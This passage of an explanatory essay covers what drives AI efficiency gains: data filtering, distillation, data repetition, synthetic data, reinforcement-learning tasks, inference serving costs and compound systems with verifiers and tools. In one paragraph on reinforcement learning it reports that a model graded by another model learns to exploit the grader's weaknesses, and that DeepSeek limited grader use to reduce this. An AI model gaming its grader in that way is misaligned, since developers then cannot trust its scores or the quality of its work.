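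Epoch AI's essay estimates that efficiency improves about tenfold a year across all stages of training together, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times. Its author finds even that rate hard to explain by algorithms alone. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold yearly gain would make the later model's methods about a million times more efficient. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with a different form of attention, but the two designs are otherwise fairly similar, and the author suspects that much of the gain came from better training data.

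## The case for better data

Advocates of better data argue that the content of training data, not only the amount, determines how capable a model developers can train with a given amount of compute. Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that data accounts for most of what researchers call algorithmic progress. Epoch AI repeats some of Millidge's evidence, including the shift from raw web pages to heavily processed text aimed at particular tasks, and the revenue of over $1 billion at Surge AI, a company that sells training data. Such spending shows that developers value data, but measuring how much compute better data saves requires experiments that change only the data.

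### Choosing better text

Most training text comes from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that goes back to 2007. Much of the archive consists of menus, adverts, spam and copies of other pages. Training on a token of spam takes as much compute as training on a token from a textbook.

*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) introduces a competition in which every entrant selects training text from the same pool of web pages. The competition fixes the model's size, the training recipe and the number of tokens, and scores each trained model on 53 tests, so any difference in score comes from the text, apart from chance.

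The best filter Li and colleagues found was a simple classifier. They trained it on about 200,000 examples of good text and 200,000 random web pages, used it to score every page in the pool, and kept the top 10%. The choice of good examples mattered a lot. A model with 7 billion parameters averaged 35.7 across 22 tests when the examples were Wikipedia articles, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. It averaged 41.0 when the examples were answers to instructions and popular posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. Leaked test questions do not seem to explain the high scores. When the researchers removed passages that matched MMLU questions and trained again, the MMLU score rose slightly, from 51.8% to 52.7%.

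In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) filtered web text for educational value. They had a Llama 3 model grade 460,000 pages from 0 to 5, trained a small classifier to imitate the grades, and ran it over 15 trillion tokens. They kept the pages that scored at least 3, a total of 1.3 trillion tokens, and called the result FineWeb-Edu. They then trained identical models with 1.71 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens from either the filtered or the unfiltered text. Filtering raised the MMLU score from 33% to 37%, and the score on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46% to 57%. A model trained on FineWeb-Edu reached 33.6% on MMLU after 38 billion tokens, while one trained on the next best open dataset needed about 300 billion, or eight times the compute.

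Running the classifier took 6,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips, or about $18,000 at $3 an hour. Finding a good recipe cost more. Penedo and colleagues trained over 70 models, which took about 80,000 chip-hours, because it is hard to predict what will help. For example, they expected an improvement from removing duplicate pages across all 96 snapshots of the web. But in one old snapshot, the 10% of text that remained was worse than the 90% they had removed.

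Which dataset is better also depends on the test. Li and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters on 280 billion tokens from each dataset. The model trained on their own dataset scored 50.8% on MMLU, while the one trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 37.3%. *SmolLM2* (2025) reports that FineWeb-Edu did better on MMLU after training on 350 billion tokens of each, and that Li's dataset was ahead only on tests of common sense. Differences in the models or in how the researchers posed the questions may explain the conflict. FineWeb-Edu also contains proportionally less about business, travel and entertainment, and models trained on it are worse at predicting ordinary web text, so some of its advantage comes from its similarity to exam material.

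Li and colleagues' most quoted result compares their full model, which has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 2.6 trillion tokens, with Meta's Llama 3 8B. Their model scored 64% on MMLU, close to the 66% of Llama 3 8B, which used 6.6 times as much compute. The comparison is not controlled, because the training recipes differ. Llama 3 8B was also trained on almost 1,900 tokens per parameter, and at that point more text adds little, so slightly better text can make up for a large difference in compute. Li and colleagues' model was also weaker at code and mathematics.

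### Distillation

In distillation, a strong model, the teacher, produces the training material for a smaller one, the student. In the original version, both models read the same text. At each position the teacher assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, and training adjusts the student to minimise

**Σ p_teacher × ln(p_teacher / p_student)**

summed over the vocabulary. The sum is zero when the two models agree. Ordinary text shows only which word came next, while the teacher's probabilities also show which other words were plausible, so the student learns more from each token.

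Another version needs only the teacher's written answers. The developer collects questions, has the teacher answer them with its reasoning written out, and discards answers that are wrong or unreadable. The student then learns to predict the remaining answers one token at a time, as in ordinary training. The teacher may have needed millions of attempts to find a way of reasoning that works, but the student trains only on the successful results.

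DeepSeek used this version with its reasoning model R1, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of about 805,000 training samples, averaging 5,355 tokens each. To make the roughly 600,000 reasoning samples in the set, DeepSeek had an earlier version of the model write several answers to each question and kept the correct ones. It then trained Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on the full set. According to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), the trained models with 32 and 70 billion parameters did better than OpenAI's o1-mini at coding and mathematics.

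*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that DeepSeek also tried running large-scale reinforcement learning directly on a 32-billion-parameter model instead of using distillation. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that the distilled models did better. It is apparently harder for a small model to discover a good way to reason than to copy one.

The 805,000 samples contain about 4.3 billion tokens. One pass over them with the 32-billion-parameter student takes about 8×10²⁰ FLOP, using C ≈ 6ND. Training R1's base model on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP, or 4,000 times as much. The student started from an already trained Qwen model, so the smaller figure covers only the compute for adding the reasoning. How much compute distillation saves when the model is run depends on the student's size. The 32-billion-parameter student does almost as much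 arithmetic per token as R1, though it needs far less memory, while a 7-billion-parameter student does about a fifth as much arithmetic as R1.

Distillation requires a teacher model to be trained before the student. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the performance of Google's BERT model with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of BERT's training compute. Including the compute used to train BERT, the total is 103%. Studies of progress usually count only the student's compute, so distillation shows up as a large gain in efficiency. It does little to advance the frontier, because the teacher must have a capability before a student can copy it.

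Distillation may greatly reduce the cost of matching older levels of capability. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that it explains most of the roughly threefold yearly gain in the efficiency of running models. If that is right, the price of a fixed capability falls partly because a few developers keep paying for new frontier models.

### How much text there is

Strict filtering leaves little text. Li and colleagues started with 240 trillion tokens and kept 3.8 trillion. Under the 20-to-1 rule, a training run as large as Grok 4's would need 41 trillion tokens. The unfiltered pool is almost six times that amount, but the filtered set is less than a tenth of it.

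Estimates of when text will run out depend on what counts as high-quality text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) cites an early forecast by Villalobos and colleagues that developers would exhaust high-quality English text by 2024. The shortage is likely to grow whatever the standard, because web text grows roughly linearly while training compute grows exponentially, as *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) points out.

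One remedy is to train on the same text several times. Muennighoff and colleagues trained over 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters, to find out how quickly repeated text loses its value. They replaced the D in the Chinchilla formula with

**D′ = U + U·R\*·(1 − e^(−R/R\*))**

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and D′ is the amount of fresh text that would be equally useful. They estimated R\* at about 15, which gives these values:

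| Passes over the same text | Equivalent passes over fresh text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 10.5 |
| 40 | 14.9 |
| No limit | 16 |

Training on the same data for up to four passes works almost as well as training on new data. An 8.7-billion-parameter model trained on 44 billion tokens four times had a final loss only 0.5% higher than one trained on 178 billion different tokens. After about 16 passes, more compute adds very little. Heavy repetition can be even worse than the formula predicts. In some runs with 44 passes, the loss started to rise partway through.

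By this formula, a developer would have to train on Li's 3.8 trillion tokens about 17 times to match 41 trillion fresh ones. That means processing 64 trillion tokens, which takes over 50% more compute for a model of the same size. The extra compute needed would probably be larger still, because the full formula also discounts models that are very large for the amount of unique text. A looser filter would require fewer repeats but let in worse text, so the best filter for a small model may be too strict for a frontier one.

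Adding code can stretch a limited supply of text. Muennighoff and colleagues found that mixing in Python programs could help as much as doubling the text, even on tests in ordinary language. Better algorithms may also help. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) finds that when text is scarce, diffusion models, which fill in missing words, outperform models that write from left to right.

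### Text written by models

Developers can also add to the supply by having models write training text, known as synthetic data. R1's reasoning samples are an example, and Guo and colleagues give scores for the versions of R1 before and after they added the whole set of 805,000 samples:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 74.0% | 78.1% |
| Aider-Polyglot (programming) | 25.6% | 44.8% |
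| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 28.2% | 24.9% |
| C-Eval (Chinese exam questions) | 91.9% | 86.4% |

Guo and colleagues credit the large programming gain to the software examples and general text in the set. The model got worse at recalling facts, which is unsurprising because writing out its reasoning does not add facts it never learned. On mathematics, checking the answers adds information. If a model solves a problem once in ten attempts and the developer keeps only that attempt, the new training text is better than the model's usual output. Without a check, the next model also trains on the errors.

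It is less clear whether synthetic text can replace trillions of tokens of human writing. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, note that the leading developers use synthetic text widely. They did not test it themselves, and they warn that pretraining progress will stall if its gains turn out to be small.

### Tasks with checkable answers

Reinforcement learning needs a different kind of data, namely problems with a reliable way to check the answer. Nobody has to write out a solution. For R1-Zero, a version of R1 trained purely by reinforcement learning, DeepSeek used mathematics problems with known answers and programming problems with automatic tests. The model made 16 attempts at each problem, and a program rewarded correct answers and the right format. Each attempt then got a score

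**A = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards**

where the average and the standard deviation are over the 16 attempts. Training makes attempts with a positive A more likely and the others less likely. Suppose four attempts are correct and earn 1, while the other twelve earn 0. The correct ones get +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, no attempt is better than the others and the model learns nothing from the problem.

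Training problems lose their value as the model improves, so developers have to keep finding harder ones. Reinforcement learning also requires the model to succeed occasionally from the start. Millidge considers the success of reinforcement learning largely a data breakthrough, because earlier training on text had made models good enough to earn some reward.

R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps of 32 problems each, in which it made 5.3 million attempts at roughly 208,000 different problems. If attempts averaged 10,000 tokens, generating them and training on them took about 1.6×10²² FLOP, or 0.5% of the compute for the base model's training on text. The share of hardware time would be larger, because generating text uses chips less efficiently than ordinary training does. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Ho and Berg that early reasoning models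 gained as much on science and mathematics tests as they would have from a tenfold increase in training compute. Customers pay for part of this gain because the models' answers are longer.

Progress is harder where checking is slow or unreliable. DeepSeek made little use of reinforcement learning for software engineering because each attempt took so long to evaluate, and its R1 model improved little at those tasks. No simple rule can grade an essay, so another model has to do it, and with enough training the model being graded learns to exploit the grader's weaknesses. To limit this, DeepSeek used a grading model for only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final training stage.

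Developers now pay for more realistic tasks. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions on data, including reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated workplaces with tasks and automatic checks. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) predicts that data shortages will slow progress but not stop it from accelerating. It addresses the worry that automating most work would require millions of recorded examples of every job, which would take years to collect.

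### Why data's share is hard to measure

Most studies of algorithmic progress cannot separate the effect of better data from that of better algorithms. Experiments could, but loss, the usual measure of performance, can't be compared across datasets. It depends on the text a model has to predict, so a model trained on encyclopedias will score well on encyclopedias and poorly on forum posts.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) give this as one reason they ran no experiments on data. They estimate from other people's work that the gain from better data is at most a factor of 3, but they call the figure highly uncertain and leave it out of their main total. They point out that most older web datasets in Li and colleagues' comparison are within a factor of 3 of each other in efficiency, although Li and colleagues claim a factor of 10 for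 their own dataset. The limit of 3 therefore describes how much older collections of web text differ, and does not cover distillation or reinforcement-learning tasks.

Patel and Han avoided the problem with loss by grading models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. They took one published training recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models with the combinations. With 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0 and the newest recipe a gain of 3.7.

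Patel and Han measured a joint gain of 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years, compared with the 44 times expected if the two gains were independent. New data gives a gain of 12 times with the old recipe but only about 4 with the new one. The new recipe gives a gain of 3.7 times with the old data but only about 1.25 with the new data. Data contributes more in either order, but its share depends on which change comes first.

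These runs used less than a 50,000th of Chinchilla's compute, and Patel and Han suspect that filtering matters less at the frontier, because large models have more room for junk and need far more text. They also point out that small experiments cannot measure the many model improvements that make very large runs possible. But the factor of 12 could also be too low, because most of their datasets are selections from Common Crawl, so it leaves out synthetic data and text written by paid experts.

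Even training on natural text is hard to separate from distillation. DeepSeek trained R1's base model only on web pages and e-books, but Guo and colleagues found that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. A study that excludes every model its developer calls distilled can therefore still count some capability gained from other models' answers as algorithmic progress.

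## Making the same model cheaper to run

Better algorithms and data lower prices by letting a smaller model match a larger one. Prices can also fall while the model stays the same, because the cost of a token depends heavily on how the operator runs the model.

### Why writing wastes most of a chip

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step, the chip computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, picks one and adds it to the text. In a dense model, every step uses all the weights. The chip's arithmetic circuits can hold only a tiny part of them, so the chip has to fetch the weights from its main memory each time.

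Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, gives a formula for the simplest case, a dense model on one chip with short texts:

**time per step = the larger of pN/B and 2Nb/C**

N is the number of parameters, p is the number of bytes per parameter, and B is the number of bytes the memory can deliver per second. The batch size b is the number of users whose texts the chip extends in the same step, and C is the number of operations the chip can do per second. The first term is the time to fetch the weights, and the second is the time to do the arithmetic. The chip can do both at once, so the step takes as long as the slower of the two.

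A model with 70 billion parameters at one byte each takes up 70 gigabytes. To generate each token for a single user, an Nvidia H100 has to read all of it from memory, which takes about 21 milliseconds at the chip's bandwidth of up to 3.35 terabytes a second. The arithmetic for that token is 140 billion operations, which the chip can finish in 0.07 milliseconds, so its arithmetic circuits are idle more than 99% of the time. The user gets 48 tokens a second. At that speed a million tokens take 5.8 hours and, if the chip rents for $2 an hour, cost about $12.

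### Batching

Once the chip has fetched the weights, it can use them for many users' texts. With 32 users, the arithmetic takes 2.2 milliseconds, far less than the fetching, so the step still takes 21 milliseconds. But it now produces 32 tokens, and the cost falls to about $0.36 per million tokens. At about 300 users, the arithmetic takes as long as the fetching, and the cost is about 4 cents per million tokens. Beyond that, each extra user makes every step longer, so the cost per token stops falling.

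Real services' costs are well above 4 cents. The example assumes that memory and arithmetic always run at their rated speeds and that enough users are always waiting. It also leaves out the stored context of each conversation, which takes up memory and takes time to read. The weights alone fill 70 of the H100's 80 gigabytes, leaving little room for the context of 300 conversations.

*Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) cites a test in which Zhuang and colleagues cut the cost of running medical language models by a factor of 2.6 when they batched 48 simultaneous requests instead of 8 on Nvidia A800 chips. If fetching the weights were the only cost, six times as many requests would have cut the cost sixfold. The test also started from a batch of 8, so its result leaves out the steepest savings, which come at very low traffic.

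A service can regain speed by splitting the model over several chips, so that each fetches only part of the weights. But the chips must then exchange results about four times in every layer, and each exchange adds a fixed delay. In a simple version of Erdil's calculation, Llama 3 70B runs fastest on about 26 H100s, at 234 tokens a second, and adding more chips slows it down. By the same reasoning, a dense model's top speed should fall with the square root of its size. This fits well with measurements Erdil cites, in which Google's PaLM models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters needed at least 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token.

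Reading a prompt is cheaper per token than writing an answer because the model already has the whole text and can process many tokens each time it fetches its weights from memory. Erdil estimates that writing uses about 17% of the chip's arithmetic capacity and reading 50% or more, so a token read should cost about a third as much as a token written. DeepSeek's peak rates for V4 Pro, $1.32 for reading and $3.96 for writing, have exactly this ratio. Operators can also use the capacity that writing leaves idle. Sarathi-Serve, a system described in *Computational Challenges in Token Economics* (2026), does this by cutting long prompts into pieces and processing them alongside the writing steps.

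### Lower precision

An operator can round a finished model's weights to fewer bits (quantization). The example above uses 8 bits (one byte) per weight. At 4 bits, the weights take up 35 gigabytes and a step takes about 10 milliseconds, which halves the cost and leaves more memory for stored context.

Erdil calculated the effect for Llama 3 70B with a fuller model of the hardware that includes communication between chips. The table shows the setups that give the best balance of speed and price for customers who value speed highly.

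| Bits per weight | Tokens per second for each user | Cost per million tokens | H100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 83 | $0.70 | 13 |
| 8 | 99 | $0.37 | 7 |
| 4 | 122 | $0.23 | 4 |

Going from 16 bits to 8 saves 47%, and going from 8 to 4 saves another 38%. The second step probably saves less because the calculation keeps the model's intermediate results at 16 bits. These figures are theoretical and assume well-run hardware, so an actual service may save less.

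Rounding can make answers worse, as with the 9-point gap on the AIME that Gao and colleagues found. The loss may still be worth accepting. If the success rate fell from 90% to 81%, a buyer would need 11% more attempts per solved task but would still spend less overall with tokens that cost 38% less. The calculation changes if wrong answers are expensive to detect.

### Storing earlier context

A transformer generates each new token using the keys and values of all the earlier ones. Those keys and values don't change as the text grows, so the chip stores them in a KV cache. Without it, the model would have to process the whole text again for every new token.

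The cache saves arithmetic but gives the chips more data to read. Mistral Large 2, a dense model with 123 billion parameters, stores about 360 kilobytes per token. After 100,000 tokens, the cache holds 36 gigabytes, and the chips must read all of it to write each new token. Erdil calculates that this reading alone costs $6.06 per million tokens written. Batching doesn't reduce this cost, because each user has a different context. With seven users at this length, the chips read more stored context than weights. The $0.36 in the example therefore applies only to short texts.

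Developers can shrink the cache by changing the model's design. DeepSeek-V3 stores keys and values in a compressed form, which requires more arithmetic but takes only about 60 kilobytes per token, a sixth as much as Mistral Large 2. Operators can also waste less memory. vLLM, a widely used serving program, reduces the unusable gaps between stored contexts, so more conversations fit on a chip and batches can be larger.

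Stored context saves even more computation when the operator keeps it between requests. This matters most for agents, systems in which a model uses tools to work through a long task. After each tool use, the harness resends the whole history to the model with a little new text at the end. If the operator has kept the keys and values for that history, the model needs to process only the new text. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) assumes that a model running as an agent reads 25,000 or 128,000 tokens for every 1,000 it writes.

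Reusing exact keys and values doesn't affect the answers, but it works only up to the first word where the new request differs from the old one. Long conversations also strain the chip's fast memory. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, points out that operators then have to move stored contexts to ordinary memory or disks, and fetching them back takes time.

### Speculative decoding

In speculative decoding, a small draft model quickly guesses the next few tokens. The large model then checks them all in one step, much as it would read a prompt, using computing capacity that would otherwise sit idle.

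The large model accepts a guessed token with probability min(1, p/q), where p and q are the probabilities that the large model and the draft model, respectively, assign to that token. At the first rejection, it discards the remaining guesses and draws a replacement from a distribution that corrects for the draft model's errors. The output has exactly the same probabilities as text the large model generates alone, so quality does not drop.

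If the draft model proposes g tokens and the large model accepts each with probability a, a round produces on average

**(1 − a^g) / (1 − a)**

tokens. With four guesses and an acceptance rate of 80%, that is 2.95 tokens. Suppose the draft model for the 70-billion-parameter example has 8 billion parameters, and both fit on the chip. Four draft steps take about 10 milliseconds and the check takes 21, so a token takes about 10 milliseconds on average instead of 21. For a single user, the speed doubles and the cost halves.

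Erdil measured acceptance rates of 70% to 90% for pairs of Llama models. The resulting speed gains are again theoretical. At an acceptance rate of 80%, the most efficient set-up for Llama 3.1 405B goes from 35 to 71 tokens a second and costs 12% more per token. Llama 3 70B goes from 69 to 95 tokens a second, a 38% increase, at almost the same cost. The paper's text gives this increase as 66%. There is also indirect evidence that sellers use speculative decoding. In 2024 the leading seller of Llama 3 70B offered a combination of speed and price that Erdil's calculation could not reproduce with 8-bit weights alone, but could when speculative decoding was added.

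Speculative decoding uses extra arithmetic to draft guesses and to check the ones it rejects. This adds almost no time when the chip would otherwise be idle while data arrives from memory, but a very large batch leaves little spare computing capacity. The savings from speculative decoding and batching therefore don't simply multiply. Services that must keep batches small to respond quickly gain the most from speculative decoding.

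### Chips that suit long contexts

Newer chips have improved more at this kind of work than their peak arithmetic suggests. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an index for Epoch AI that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 18 November 2026) reported that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic had grown 2.6-fold.

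The Russian technology site iXBT explains Epoch AI's method in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). Epoch AI compared all the AI chips sold up to the second quarter of 2025 with all those sold up to the second quarter of 2026. It estimated how many requests each type of chip could serve at once if every request had 262,000 tokens in the cache and about 1,000 new ones to process. Because shipments and the mix of hardware are uncertain, Epoch AI's 90% range is that capacity grew by a factor of 4.2 to 5.1.

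Most of the difference between the two growth rates comes from Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which provide about 73% of the capacity for agents but 50% of the peak arithmetic. Epoch AI estimates that one GB300, a recent Blackwell chip, can handle eight times as much agent work as an H200 from the previous generation.

The average unit of peak arithmetic could support about 1.8 times as much work by agents as a year earlier (4.6 divided by 2.6). A measure of chip performance per dollar that counts only peak arithmetic would not include this gain. But the cost of running an agent did not necessarily fall by the same factor, because the index leaves out the cost of the chips.

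The index also describes what the hardware could do in theory. In a test with the open-weight model Kimi K3, the GB300 processed only about half as much as estimated. The growth rate of 4.6 is still right if older chips fall short by the same proportion, but it is too high if operators have had time to get closer to the older chips' limits.

Epoch AI expects growth to slow. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity for agents as those sold a year earlier, less than the 4.6-fold growth of the whole stock. Nvidia's move from the GB300 to the VR200 should raise capacity per chip by a factor of about 2.2, compared with 8 for the move from the H200 to the GB300.

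### Training a smaller model for longer

A developer who expects heavy use can also plan for it before training, by choosing a smaller model and giving it more text than the 20-to-1 rule advises. That rule counts only the compute used in training. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, instead looked for the model that reaches a given loss with the least compute over its whole life. They minimise

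**6ND + 2NT**

where D is the number of training tokens and T is the number of tokens the model will read and write for its users. The size of the model, N, multiplies both terms. When T is large, it therefore pays to make N smaller, even though D has to grow to keep the loss the same.

In their main example, a developer wants the quality of a compute-optimal model with 13 billion parameters and expects to serve 2 trillion tokens. Training a 7-billion-parameter model to the same loss saves 1.7×10²² FLOP in total, or 17%. Those two figures are enough to work out the rest, in units of 10²² FLOP:

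| Model | Training | Serving 2 trillion tokens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion parameters | 4.8 | 5.2 | 10.0 |
| 7 billion parameters | 5.5 | 2.8 | 8.3 |

The smaller model needs an extra 0.7×10²² FLOP of training. It then saves 12 billion operations on each token served, because it has 6 billion fewer parameters and each parameter takes two operations per token. It therefore has to serve about 0.6 trillion tokens before the savings exceed the extra training compute. A service that handles a billion tokens a day would take more than a year and a half to reach that point, while one that handles ten billion would take two months. The developer has to guess the demand before training starts, and if a better model soon replaces this one, it may never save as much compute as the extra training used.

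The smaller model also needs about 1.3 trillion tokens of training text instead of 0.6 trillion. Meta has gone much further in this direction, training its first 7-billion-parameter Llama on 1 trillion tokens, the Llama 2 version on 2 trillion, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion.

Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters and found that the loss kept falling as they trained on more text, though only the smallest model was trained on as many as 10,000 tokens per parameter. They also found that a formula fitted to ordinary training runs, with up to about 100 tokens per parameter, overestimates the benefit of much longer ones. A developer who relies on such a formula will therefore need more text than planned, and the break-even point will come later.

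Counting operations understates how much money a smaller model saves, because an operation costs more when generating text than in training. Sardana and colleagues assume that training uses 50% of a chip's arithmetic capacity and generating text only 1%. On these assumptions, a 70-billion-parameter model that follows the Chinchilla rule and serves 2 trillion tokens costs 36% more than the cheapest model of equal quality, though it needs only 1.3% more operations than the one that uses the fewest.

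The 1% assumption is too pessimistic for a busy service. In the H100 example, it corresponds to a batch of about three users. A batch of 32 users would raise the figure to about 11%, and Erdil estimates 17% for a well-run service. Good batching therefore makes each token cheaper and weakens the case for an especially small model.

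## The case for system design over scale

Serving engineering makes each token cheaper without changing the model's task. Advocates of system design change the task by building compound systems, which combine model calls with documents, tools and checks. Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues (2024) argue in *The shift from models to compound AI systems* that in many applications, building such a system returns more per dollar than using a larger model.

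The essay gives the example of a programming contest. Suppose the best model solves 30% of the problems, and tripling its training budget would raise that to 35%, still too unreliable to win. A system that generates many programs with the existing model and tests each one might solve 80%. These numbers are made up, but the essay cites AlphaCode, DeepMind's contest-programming system, as evidence that gains this large are possible.

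The essay makes three claims: a system gives better results per dollar than a larger model, it achieves results that no single model can at any price, and developers can improve it faster because they don't have to wait for a training run. The evidence for each claim is quite different.

The essay also describes needs that scale alone can't meet. Training data stops at some date, so an application that needs this morning's prices has to look them up. A company may want answers drawn only from files that a particular employee is allowed to open, which is hard to arrange with one model trained on everything. Training can't guarantee that a model will avoid a behaviour, but software around the model can block bad outputs or attach citations. Finally, each model has a fixed level of quality and cost, while applications need different levels. GitHub Copilot uses small, carefully tuned models because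 the best ones cost too much for suggesting code as someone types. Many legal clients would pay a few dollars instead of a few cents for a correct opinion, but a single call to GPT-4 gave them no way to spend more for better quality.

Databricks, which sells software for building such systems, found that 60% of language-model applications used retrieval and 30% chained several steps. Developers evidently find these methods useful, but few could have trained a larger model instead.

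### Repeated attempts and a checker

A model that succeeds on 30% of attempts has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts (1 − 0.7⁵). Five attempts cost five times as much as one, and they help only if a checker can pick out the right answer.

A system that always makes five attempts solves 83% of tasks, so it uses 6.0 attempts per solved task (5/0.83). A single attempt solves 30%, which works out to 3.3 attempts per solved task (1/0.3). If the system stops as soon as the checker accepts an answer, it averages 2.8 attempts per task, or 3.3 per solved task. Repeated sampling therefore solves more tasks but doesn't reduce the number of attempts per solved task.

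The system can still be cheaper than the larger model. Under the 20-to-1 rule, tripling the training compute makes a model about 1.7 times larger, so each attempt costs about 1.7 times as much. If the larger model succeeds on 35% of attempts, each solved task costs as much as 4.9 attempts by the smaller model. With the essay's numbers and a free, perfect checker, the system costs less per solved task, even before counting the larger model's extra training.

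The 83% figure holds only if all problems are equally hard. If the model solves half of them 60% of the time and never solves the rest, its average is still 30%, but it solves just under half of the problems in five attempts. Such differences in difficulty may be one reason real systems make so many attempts. AlphaCode 2 generates up to a million programs for one problem.

Programming suits this method because a computer can run the candidate programs. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) describes how the first AlphaCode chose among them. AlphaCode discarded programs that failed the example tests in the problem statement, ran the rest on tests written by another model, and grouped the programs that behaved alike. It then submitted one program from each of the ten largest groups, and a problem counted as solved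 if any of the ten was right.

An imperfect checker limits how often a system can return a correct program, however many attempts it makes. Suppose a model writes a correct program in 30% of independent attempts, and the checker accepts every correct program and 10% of wrong ones. If the system makes up to five attempts and returns the first program accepted, it returns a correct program 73% of the time, a wrong one 17% of the time and nothing 10% of the time. Unlimited attempts would raise the share of correct results only to 81%, because the checker would still accept some wrong programs.

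When a system has no test to check answers against, it can sample several and choose the most common. For its MMLU result, Google sampled 32 reasoned answers to each question from its Gemini model and used the most common one if enough agreed. This scored 90.0%, compared with 83.7% when Gemini answered after seeing five solved examples. GPT-4 scored 86.4% with five examples, so the voting system changed which company appeared to lead. The result supports the claim that a system can score higher than the model alone, though this one required at least 32 calls per question.

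### Tools, retrieval and other improvements after training

In retrieval, the software searches a collection of documents for passages related to the question and adds them to the prompt. The facts can then stay in the documents rather than the model's parameters, so a smaller model may be enough, and the operator can update the facts without retraining the model. With tools, the model writes a request, such as a sum for a calculator, and the software runs it and returns the result as text.

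Davidson and colleagues converted the published benefits of such methods into compute-equivalent gains. Their survey covers tools, prompting, programs that structure a model's work, ways of choosing among several answers, and fine-tuning (further training) on better data. Most of the improvements were worth more than a 5-fold increase in training compute, and some more than a 20-fold increase. Adding one typically took less than 1% of the compute used to train the original model. However, the effect on the cost of each answer ranged from no increase to an increase of about 200-fold.

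A compute-equivalent gain measures savings in training, but a buyer also needs to know what each answer costs. The last column of the table estimates that cost by multiplying the survey's figure for the extra cost of inference by the ratio of the two models' sizes.

| Method | Smaller model that used it | Larger model it beat | Compute-equivalent gain | Arithmetic per answer, relative to the larger model |
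|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools such as a calculator and a search engine | Toolformer, 6.7 billion parameters | GPT-3, 175 billion | over 20 | 0.04 |
| Retrieval of similar text | RETRO, 425 million | The same kind of model without retrieval, 7.5 billion | 17 | 0.06 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | PaLM, 62 billion | PaLM, 540 billion | 9 | up to 1.1 |
| 100 attempts rated by a trained verifier | GPT-3, 6 billion | GPT-3, 175 billion | over 26 | about 8 |

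Tools and retrieval support the claim about results per dollar, although the estimates leave out the cost of running the tools. Step-by-step reasoning saves compute in training but may not save any when people use the model. The verifier system takes far less compute to train than the model it beats, but costs about eight times as much per answer.

The gains are also narrow. Toolformer did better on facts, arithmetic and dates but not on translation, even though it had a translation tool. Retrieval helped a great deal on two collections of text and hardly at all on two others. A larger training run usually improves performance on all of these tasks.

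Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and have little confidence in any single figure. Researchers may publish results on the tests where their methods do best. Many of the large models in the comparisons also used their compute inefficiently. PaLM 540B, for instance, had only 1.4 training tokens per parameter, so a better-balanced model would have needed less compute to match the improvement. The refitted Chinchilla formula gives a rough estimate of this bias. With model size and data in balance, closing the gap in loss between the two GPT-3 models in the table would still take about 17 times the compute, rather than 26.

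A compute-equivalent gain can also be high because extra training does little to improve scores on that test. It is meaningless when no model can do the task alone, so the survey gives no figure for several agents. The survey's highest figures are over 2,000 for mathematics and over 3,900 for following instructions, but both involve fine-tuning on better data, so they are not evidence for system design alone. The survey also has too little data to show how much of each gain remains when a developer combines several methods.

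### Spending more computation on each question

Sampling a hundred answers to every question wastes money on the easy ones. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested whether a system does better if it adapts to the difficulty of the question. They gave a version of Google's PaLM 2 500 competition-style mathematics problems, sorted into five levels by how often the model solved each one in 2,048 attempts.

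One study compared independent attempts with two other ways of using compute. In the first, a verifier scores each step of a solution and the system continues the most promising ones. In the second, the model revises its earlier answers. On easy questions, it was best to use all the compute on revisions, because the first answer was usually close. On harder questions, a mix of independent attempts and revisions worked better. But when revising, the model turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones, so the system still needed a vote or a verifier to choose among the versions.

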